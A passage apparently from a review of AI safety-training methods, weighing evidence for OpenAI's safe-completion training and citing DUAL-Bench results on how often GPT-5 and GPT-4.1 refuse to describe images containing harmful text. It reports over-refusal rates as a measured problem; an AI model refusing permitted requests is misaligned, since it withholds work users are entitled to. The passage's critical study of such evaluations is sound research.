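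The evidence also comes mostly from the methods' developers. OpenAI used its own traffic, policy and graders, and outsiders can't repeat the controlled comparison without its two models. This section's results for five other methods also come from their developers' tests, though most of these used public prompts and open models that others could check. DUAL-Bench, by Ren and colleagues, offers some outside evidence on GPT-5, which refused far less often than GPT-4.1 to describe images with harmful text. The smaller GPT-5 Nano often added a warning to its description, which is close to what safe-completion training rewards. But GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in much more than their safety training, and it is easier to describe an image safely than to safely answer a question about pathogens.
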